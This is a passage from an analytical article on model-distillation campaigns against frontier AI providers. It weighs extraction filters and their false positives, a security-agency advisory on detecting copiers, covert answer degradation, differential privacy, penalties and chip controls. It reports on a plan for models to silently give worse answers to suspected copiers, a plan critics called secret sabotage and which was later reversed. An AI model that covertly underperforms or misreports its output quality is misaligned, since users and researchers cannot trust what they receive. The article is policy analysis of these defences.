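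Even if a defence really cut the reasoning tokens that copiers collect by 99 percent, it would not necessarily cut their compute savings by as much. They can still collect final answers and summaries, which were enough for Javaheri and colleagues to rebuild useful traces. The remaining reasoning tokens can also be useful. By the earlier estimate, Alibaba's campaign collected between 0.15 and 1.5 trillion tokens. If a tenth of those were reasoning, a 99 percent reduction would leave between 150 million and 1.5 billion. That is fewer than the 4.3 billion tokens in R1's fine-tuning set, but at least 30 times as many as in s1's thousand examples.

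OpenAI and Google have published less than Anthropic about how well their defences work. Neither OpenAI's February letter to Congress nor Google's report of an attack on Gemini includes a before-and-after figure to compare with Anthropic's. More recently, outside researchers reported a flaw that exposed hidden reasoning from both OpenAI and Anthropic models.

### Costs to honest customers

Even with a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, many of the customers a filter blocks may be innocent if copying is rare. For example, if the filter catches 90 percent of extraction attempts, and fewer than about 1,100 of every million requests are such attempts, most of the requests it blocks will be legitimate.

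| Share of requests that are attempts | Attempts blocked | Honest requests blocked | Honest share of all blocked requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 9,000 | 990 | 10% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 53% |

Programs that make many requests are also more likely to trigger the filter. If each legitimate request had an independent 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm, a programming session of 200 requests would have an 18 percent chance of at least one. But false alarms probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so most customers would see none and a few would see many.

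The documentation suggests who those few might be. A developer can trigger the extraction filter by asking Claude to fill in a reasoning section before its answer, or to keep a log of its thinking. Anthropic recommends asking for a short explanation or reading the summarized reasoning instead. It advises against trying another model, so these developers have to rewrite their prompts, and they also pay for the blocked request.

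Other developers have had to adapt their software to the rules on moving reasoning. When the API drops reasoning from an unlinked account, the next response may be slower and use more tokens. This could happen to someone who switches between work and personal accounts mid-task, though Anthropic automatically links accounts under the same parent organization.

Anthropic also bears some of the cost. It says it has turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. It gives no exact token count or dollar amount. At $25 per million tokens, each trillion would be worth $25 million, but the real figure is probably much lower because customers pay less for text the model reads than for text it writes.

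### The agencies' advice on detection and sharing

In their September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI asked American AI companies to detect suspicious use, subtly alter the answers they give suspected copiers, and share what they learn with one another.

To detect attackers, the agencies suggest looking for accounts that run around the clock, subscriptions that carry as much traffic as a large company's would, and new accounts that reach their limits immediately. Help Net Security reports that they also recommend stronger identity checks. Each sign has innocent explanations. For example, an automated service runs at night, and a new customer may have a large job waiting. A company should make fewer mistakes if it combines several signs than if it bans accounts based on one.

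Sharing information matters because copiers spread their requests over several providers. The agencies describe systems that automatically switch to another route when one is blocked. If a campaign splits 900,000 requests a day evenly among three American developers, and reaches each developer's models through three cloud services, each of the nine routes carries only 100,000 and no single company sees the whole pattern. The agencies want companies to compare network addresses, request volumes, timing and the third-party services involved. Anthropic made a similar appeal in its October post, since a block on its own platform does little if the same model remains available through a less careful reseller. However, companies could share data about honest customers they wrongly suspect, and one provider's mistake could then affect those customers at other providers.

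### Altered answers

The agencies' second recommendation, to degrade the answers given to suspected copiers, attracted the most attention. *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (Hsiao, 2026) calls it the advisory's most operationally striking recommendation because it is neither a block nor a ban. According to Help Net Security, a provider could limit how deeply the model reasons, vary the steps it takes to reach the correct answer, or make its style inconsistent. The provider could also switch a suspected copier to a weaker model without saying so.

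The agencies are inconsistent about how sure a company should be before it alters its responses. Their summary recommends doing so for "suspected" attempts. Hsiao says the measure is for high-confidence cases, and Help Net Security reports separate advice on changing answers without notice once a company has confirmed the copying. A company that acts on suspicion will affect many more honest customers than one that waits until it is more certain.

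An honest customer who receives a refusal knows that something is wrong and can complain or go elsewhere, but one who receives a subtly worse answer may use it in a program or a piece of research without noticing. Anthropic says that some of the copiers' traffic came from ordinary users who didn't know they were talking to Claude. Even when a company correctly identifies a copier's account, the altered answers may therefore reach people who know nothing about the distillation.

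Anthropic had tried a version of this three months earlier, when it released Claude Fable 5 in June. The model's safety documentation said that Anthropic would quietly reduce the quality of answers to requests that seemed aimed at developing leading language models. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, Nathan Lambert called this "appalling", and Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, called it "shockingly hostile". Critics feared that researchers would unknowingly test a weakened model and publish wrong results.

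Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that researchers and developers accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage". The company gave in the day after the release. It would still send such requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, but would tell the user. Its current documentation describes the same approach, in which the response names the model that wrote it.

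*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, a critical post from the time of the release, points out that Anthropic was already telling users when it switched models over distillation, cybersecurity or biology, so it could have used visible safeguards instead of silent ones. The post also questions whether anyone can draw a clear line between developing leading models and other AI research, including much safety research.

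The agencies seem aware of part of the problem, since they advise companies to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators when they change a model. That would help an institute with a contract, but companies probably wouldn't notify a graduate student who tests the model through an ordinary account.

Secrecy helps because a copier who doesn't notice the change has no reason to open another account. But the agencies also report that Chinese companies use quality checks to detect such countermeasures. In laboratory tests, simple cleaning often restored much of the value of altered text. Sending copiers to a weaker model might not work well either, because the best teacher for a given student is sometimes a smaller model. The measure could therefore fail against the copiers with the largest budgets while still misleading ordinary users.

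The agencies also suggest differential privacy, which adds controlled noise to a model's outputs. In its standard form, it requires that for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set of possible results S,

P(result from D is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(result from D′ is in S)

A smaller ε means more noise and stronger privacy. The noise hides whether any one record was in the data. A skill such as solving equations appears in thousands of answers, and the random errors partly cancel out when many answers are combined (the error in an average of 100 noisy values is a tenth of the error in one). So the noise seems better suited to protecting individual facts than general abilities. Stronger noise would also make the answers less accurate for everyone. The agencies advise combining noise with usage limits and monitoring.

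### The White House memorandum and possible penalties

In the Kratsios memo (NSTM-4) of April 2026, the White House promised to share information about foreign copying campaigns with American companies and to help those companies coordinate. It was also exploring ways to hold foreign actors accountable, according to ASIS International. Lawfare welcomed the speed of the response but called the specific commitments underwhelming. The September advisory did fulfil the promise to share information.

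Kratsios argued for action on grounds other than cost, saying that copying can remove the safeguards that keep a model's answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", Axios reports. Anthropic makes a related argument about safety. It says that Zhipu extracted cyber abilities from leading American models to develop GLM-5.3, which a US government centre then assessed as the open-weight model most capable of cyberattacks. The assessment doesn't establish how much of that ability came from Claude or any other teacher model.

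Penalties are still mostly a proposal. Anthropic asked Congress for them in June, and the administration could consider sanctions under powers it already has. Either would need a definition of the offence. A rule against fraudulent accounts and concealed resale would cover most of the conduct in Anthropic's reports, while one against training on another model's answers would cover far more, including Stanford's Alpaca and a good deal of ordinary research.

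The Chinese embassy called the memo's claims "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. The July talks in Chengdu produced no concrete commitments. But some Chinese developers later asked their regulator which uses of foreign models are acceptable, so the threat of penalties may have had some effect before any came into force.

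Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, was pessimistic about stopping distillation. He wrote in July, before Anthropic's new measures and the agencies' advisory, but his point about an ecosystem still applies, because sanctioning one developer doesn't remove the resellers and data vendors that supply the others.

### Chip controls

The United States also restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, which limits what a copier can do with the answers. Anthropic argued in February that the accusations strengthen the case for these controls because large-scale copying requires advanced chips. It added that people wrongly take Chinese developers' rapid progress as evidence that the controls have failed, when much of that progress depends on American models.

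The first part of this argument is weaker than it sounds because training on copied answers takes few chips. Suppose controls left a company with a tenth of the 2,048 chips that DeepSeek used for V3, running at the same efficiency.

| Training | Chip-hours | Time on about 205 chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On 128 billion tokens of copied answers | 23,000 | 5 days |
| The steps from V3's base model to R1 | 147,000 | 30 days |
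| V3's pretraining | 2,664,000 | 18 months |

Controls that tight would barely slow copying, but they would make it very hard to pretrain a base model and would limit reinforcement learning on the scale that Cursor used for Composer 2. How well chip controls work against a copier therefore depends on whether copied answers can replace reinforcement learning or only prepare a model for it. Millidge thinks they only prepare it, in which case the copier still needs the chips. If they can replace it, copying gets around much of the restriction, which strengthens the case for protecting the answers too.

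Chip controls may also encourage distillation, if Lambert is right that Chinese developers pay for other models' answers partly because they can't buy enough chips. A thief with stolen weights has fewer ways to work around a chip shortage, because running a very large model takes about a hundred advanced chips from the start.

### Lawful research and open models

Supporters of stronger rules argue that companies can't solve the problem alone. A company that spends billions on a model can't recover that money if rivals sell something similar for far less, and it gains little by banning accounts that reappear within hours. Copies may also lack the original's safeguards. Anthropic argues that once a developer publishes the weights of such a copy, the copy's abilities spread beyond any government's control. A government can compare evidence from several companies and impose penalties that no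 single company can.

Critics worry about how far such rules would reach. Anthropic's terms already restrict the use of Claude to develop competing models, and the company acknowledges in its documentation that the filter for this also blocks harmless machine-learning work. A law modelled on those terms would turn a dispute over a blocked request into a legal risk, which a university is less able to bear than a large company. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include companies that want protection, also says it wants to avoid discouraging legitimate uses. It considers the two aims hard to balance because distillation has both legitimate and illegitimate uses.

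Penalties on the accused developers would also affect many people who use their open-weight models lawfully. Cursor, for example, built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 under a commercial agreement that a ban on dealing with Moonshot could have prevented. Researchers also rely on Alibaba's Qwen models and used them in several of the tests of altered answers, which a broad ban on Qwen would make harder to repeat. Alibaba would still have the answers it has already collected.
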